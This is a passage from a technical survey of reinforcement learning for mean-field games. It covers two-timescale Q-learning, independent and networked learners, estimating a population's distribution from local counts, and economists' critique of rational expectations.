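If the distribution μ changes much more slowly than Q, the learner has time to find a best response to an almost fixed distribution, as an equilibrium requires. If μ changes much faster, it adjusts to each change of policy before Q changes much. This resembles the planner's problem, where everyone switches policy at once. The same algorithm might therefore find an equilibrium or solve the planner's problem, depending only on the ratio of the two rates.

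Angiuli and colleagues tested this on a line with 41 positions and 21 possible speeds. Each agent is penalised for being far from position 0.6 and from 1.5 times the population's average position m, and everyone receives a further penalty of 5m². An individual can't change m and so ignores the further penalty, which leads to an average position of 0.8 at equilibrium. A planner takes that penalty into account and chooses an average of about 0.05. After 80,000 simulated episodes, the algorithm came close to the equilibrium when the distribution was updated slowly and close to the planner's solution when it was updated quickly, though the second result was noisier.

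However, the ratio of the learning rates can't be the whole explanation. If the algorithm keeps only one estimate μ, then whenever Q and μ stop changing, Q is optimal against μ, and μ is the distribution that the resulting policy produces. These are the two conditions for an equilibrium, and neither involves the learning rates.

*Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control* (Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a two-state example. Being in state 1 costs an agent 1 per step, and agents in either state incur a shared cost of 5 times the share of the population in state 0. An agent can stay or switch, and its choice fails 1% of the time. No individual can change the shared cost, so every agent tries to be in state 0. At equilibrium, 99% of the population is there, and the average cost is 4.96 per step. A planner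 would put 99% in state 1, for an average of 1.04. But a learner with one estimate μ assigns the same shared cost to both actions, so it always favours state 0 and would not stay at the planner's solution.

The 2023 paper therefore gives the planner a separate algorithm, with one distribution for every pair of state and action. For the pair (s, a), it simulates an agent that always takes a in s and follows the current policy in every other state, and it estimates the distribution from that agent's history. Suppose the current policy is to leave state 0 and stay in state 1. An agent that instead stays in state 0 will split its time evenly between the two states, so the shared cost for that pair is 2.5. If the agent leaves state 0, the shared cost is 0.05. This lets the algorithm estimate the effect of everyone changing their behaviour in state 0. In the experiments, both algorithms learned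 Q-values that matched the exact ones to about two decimal places. For ten states and three actions, the planner's version stores 30 distributions of ten shares each, which is still far fewer numbers than a grid needs.

The original experiment had no separate distribution for each pair, yet it got close to the planner's solution, possibly because its distribution estimate changed so quickly. Even in the last episode, the agent's latest position had a weight of about 18% in μ, so the agent's own movements noticeably changed the crowd it was penalised for. This would push it towards the planner's choice.

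*Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field solutions?* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studies the same puzzle using a pair of update rules constructed to have two stable resting points. In simulations with rates of 1 and 0.001, the rules reached one point when μ was updated slowly and the other when Q was updated slowly, wherever they started. So the rates can determine which resting point the rules reach. But these rules don't describe a population of agents, and in a mean-field problem with a single μ, all the resting points are equilibria.

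The convergence theorems also need strong assumptions. The 2023 proof requires a positive probability of moving from any state to any other in a single step, which rules out agents who walk between neighbouring cells of a map. An and colleagues cover every ratio of fixed learning rates, but they assume that movements change smoothly with Q even though the agent always takes the action that looks best. This assumption fails if two actions with different consequences are nearly tied, because a tiny change in Q can then switch the agent's choice. Their theorem also doesn't identify which resting point the algorithm approaches.

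Two-timescale Q-learning is still a central method, even though its learner never observes the population. The learner must receive the reward r(s, a, μ) that would arise if its estimate μ of the population were correct, whatever the real population is doing. Benjamin and Abate (2026), in *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation*, object that only a simulator can supply such rewards. A real driver's reward, for example, depends on the actual traffic, not on the driver's estimate of it.

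### Independent learners on one continuing run

Yardim and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, drop the simulator of an infinite population. N agents play one stationary game that never restarts, and the only thing the algorithm controls is their policies. In the independent version, each agent sees just its own states, actions and rewards. Learning proceeds in rounds:

1. All agents keep their policies fixed, and each estimates the Q-function of its own policy.
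2. Between two updates of its table, an agent plays several steps without learning, which gives the population time to settle and makes successive observations less alike.
3. At the end of the round, all agents change their policies at the same moment.

For each state s, the new policy is the set of action probabilities u that maximises

Σₐ u(a) Q(s, a) + h(u) − (1/(2η)) Σₐ (u(a) − π(a|s))².

The first term favours actions with high values. The second, h, is a bonus for randomness, such as entropy. The third penalises departures from the old policy π, and the step size η determines how heavily. With this update, called policy mirror ascent, the agents don't have to compute a full best response in every round.

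In a central version of the algorithm, one agent's experience updates a single policy that every agent copies. This version needs on the order of ε⁻² steps, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the distance from equilibrium down to ε plus the usual finite-population error of order 1/√N. Independent learners need on the order of ε^−(2+a) steps, where a is zero for sufficiently smooth games and positive otherwise. Halving ε takes four times as many steps if a = 0 and 16 times as many if a = 2.

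Independent learners may need more time because their tables contain different random errors. Their policies drift apart, so each agent learns against a population that doesn't behave as assumed in the theory. To limit the drift, the agents have to estimate their Q-functions more precisely in each round. Yardim and colleagues think the worse exponent might only reflect their method of proof.

These guarantees come with four main conditions:

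- The bonus for randomness must be large enough to make the updates a contraction, so the agents learn the equilibrium of a modified game.
- Every action must keep a positive probability throughout training.
- Every agent must be able to reach every state within a bounded time.
- The population must settle down under every fixed policy.

The last condition is stricter than it sounds, because the theorem enforces it by limiting how much an agent's next state may depend on its current state and action. The relevant constant must be below 1, but it is 1.96 in the two-state example above. To satisfy the condition, an agent's choice would have to fail more than 25% of the time, instead of 1%. A model in which agents can reliably stay where they are can't satisfy it.

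The agents aren't completely independent, since they all follow the same schedule and must agree beforehand on the number of rounds. The theorem doesn't cover drivers who start learning on different days and revise their habits at different times.

### Copying a neighbour's policy

*Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games* (Benjamin and Abate, 2023) adds a communication network to this setting. Two agents might be linked while they are within radio range, for instance, so the links can change as the agents move. After each round, linked agents exchange policies. This method's guaranteed number of samples lies between those of the central and independent versions.

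When Benjamin and Abate ran the algorithms, though, none of the three versions learned anything in a practical amount of time. The theoretical versions use each observation once and then discard it. All three began to learn once each agent had a replay buffer, a store of past observations that it can reuse many times. The buffer also made it possible to remove the bonus for randomness without harming convergence. The algorithms that worked therefore differ somewhat from the ones in the theorems. In the experiments, networked agents learned considerably faster than independent ones and often about as fast as a central learner. They also coped better than either when some updates failed or the size of the population changed.

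The 2023 experiments used tables, on maps of at most 16 × 16 cells. For the 2026 paper, Benjamin and Abate gave every agent a neural network, trained with the form of mirror descent that Wu and colleagues used for master policies. After training, each agent runs its new policy for a fixed number of steps and records the total discounted reward, σ. It then sends its network's weights and σ to its neighbours. Each agent then uses a softmax over the values of σ to choose between its own policy and those it has received.

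Suppose the temperature is 1 and three linked agents report rewards of 2, 3 and 5. Each agent adopts the best policy with probability 84%, the next with 11% and the worst with 4%. If the group settled on one policy with these probabilities, its expected reward would be about 4.65. A central learner that always distributes agent 1's policy is in effect picking at random, so its expected reward would be about 3.33.

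The proof that networked agents can learn faster than a central learner assumes that the whole population ends up with a single policy after each exchange, and that the reported scores rank the policies correctly. Under those assumptions, the advantage comes from selecting among the agents' policies by score. The central learner in this comparison uses one agent's data and passes on its update whether it is good or bad. A central computer could make the same selection if it collected and tested several candidate policies.

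The assumption about ranking is reasonable in coordination games, where agents benefit from doing what others do, and Benjamin and Abate concentrate on these. It can fail when agents want to avoid crowds. In the two-route game from the beginning, suppose 80% of drivers take route A. A driver on A then gets −0.8 and a driver on B gets −0.4, so "always take B" receives the best score. If everyone copies it, they all get −2. The score tells an agent how a policy does in the present mixed population, while the theorem needs to know how it would do if everyone used it. (They also tried one game that isn't about coordination, and communicating agents still earned more than independent ones.)

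The two main tasks take place on maps of 50 × 50 and 100 × 100 cells, so the larger map has 10,000 states. In one task, agents earn more when they gather in the same place, and in the other, they have to agree on which of several targets to visit. Each agent's policy depends only on its own position, and agents exchange policies once per round.

| Task on the 100 × 100 map | Independent agents | Central learner | Networked agents |
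|---|---|---|---|
| Gather anywhere | hardly improved | improved slowly | highest rewards |
| Agree on a target | hardly improved | hardly improved | highest rewards |

The networked agents converged in well under 100 rounds. The table-based versions had only just converged after 200 rounds on a map with 256 cells. On the 50 × 50 map, the central learner was better at gathering than the networked agents with the shortest communication range, but not better than those with longer ranges.

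Exploitability hardly differed between the three groups in most of these runs because the agents were playing coordination games. If the population is scattered over 10,000 cells, a single agent gains almost nothing by moving, so the scattered population is already close to an equilibrium, just as an even split is an equilibrium in the game with two bars. The results therefore support the claim that communication helps agents reach a better equilibrium, but are weaker evidence that it helps them reach one at all.

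Copying also requires agents to report their scores honestly. If one agent reports a score of 100 while its neighbours report 5, its policy will spread almost everywhere, however bad it is. Benjamin lists faulty and adversarial communication among topics for future work.

### Estimating the distribution from nearby

Some games need a policy that depends on the population distribution, which an agent with a limited view has to estimate. In the 2026 paper's method, each agent counts the agents it can see, adds the counts its neighbours report, and guesses the rest.

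Suppose 100 robots occupy ten cells. One robot can see three of the cells, which contain 30, 10 and 0 robots, and a neighbour reports 20 and 5 in two others, for a total of 65. The robot has been given the population size, so it spreads the missing 35 evenly over the other five cells, at 7 each. Robots share their counts before estimating the missing ones, so that they don't pass on estimates as counts.

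(This version works if seeing a cell means seeing everyone in it. Otherwise, agents need identity numbers so that nobody counts the same one twice. They then spread the missing agents over all the cells, because even a cell they have seen might contain more.)

The estimate is good when the unseen part of the population is spread out. If all 35 missing robots are in one cell, the total absolute difference between the estimate and the true distribution is 0.56, which makes the estimate far coarser than the grids considered earlier. Communicating over a longer range or for more rounds would reduce the error but require more messages at every step.

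Benjamin and Abate tested the method on two tasks. In one, agents push an object towards the edge of a map and must agree on which side to push from. In the other, they stay close together while fleeing from a shark that heads for the most crowded cell. The shark occasionally moves at random, which adds common noise. With a single round of communication, agents using the estimate earned almost as much reward as agents who saw the true distribution. Only those with the shortest range did slightly worse, and only in the pushing task.

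That is encouraging, but a policy that makes little use of the distribution would also lose little from a bad estimate. In both tasks an agent already observes its own position and that of the object or the shark, which may be most of what it needs. Networked agents clearly outperformed independent ones in both tasks, but the independent agents could neither communicate nor see anyone else, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of sharing policies from the value of seeing the crowd. Networked agents seemed to do better than a central learner with the true distribution at pushing, and about as well at escaping.

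### Can people forecast a distribution?

Robots can run the algorithms that their designers give them, but economists raise a more basic objection when the agents are people. Benjamin Moll sets it out in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025). Under rational expectations, people's forecasts match the model's predictions. In an economy like Krusell and Smith's, a household would therefore have to forecast the whole distribution of wealth to predict interest rates and wages. Researchers struggle to solve the resulting master equation even with powerful computers. Moll thinks ordinary households are unlikely to solve it, and proposes replacing the assumption of rational expectations.

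People don't need to calculate an equilibrium if simple habits lead them to it. The independent learners above come close to one under the right conditions without forecasting anything. But they play a stationary game, in which past rewards are a good guide to future ones. With common noise, the distribution keeps moving, and a household lives through only a handful of recessions, far too few to learn from by trial and error. Forecasting from average capital alone, as Krusell and Smith's households do, requires much less information than tracking the whole distribution, but the modeller has to solve and simulate the model repeatedly to find a forecasting rule that fits.

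Moll says a replacement should be easy to compute, agree with the evidence on how people form expectations, and remain at least partly reliable when policy changes. The candidates include expectations taken from surveys, reinforcement learning, and least-squares learning, in which people fit a simple statistical rule to past prices and update it as new data arrive.

A rule of this kind removes the distribution from the household's problem. If a household expects next year's interest rate to depend only on this year's, it needs to know only its own wealth and productivity and the current prices. With 1,000 individual states and 20 possible interest rates, its value function has 20,000 entries. The modeller still tracks the full distribution to calculate the prices that occur, but only along the path the economy takes, so no grid over distributions is necessary. However, the household's forecasts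 can be wrong for years at a time. If a central bank changes how it sets interest rates, households using a rule fitted to the old policy will make poor forecasts until enough new data have accumulated, whereas households with rational expectations would adjust immediately.
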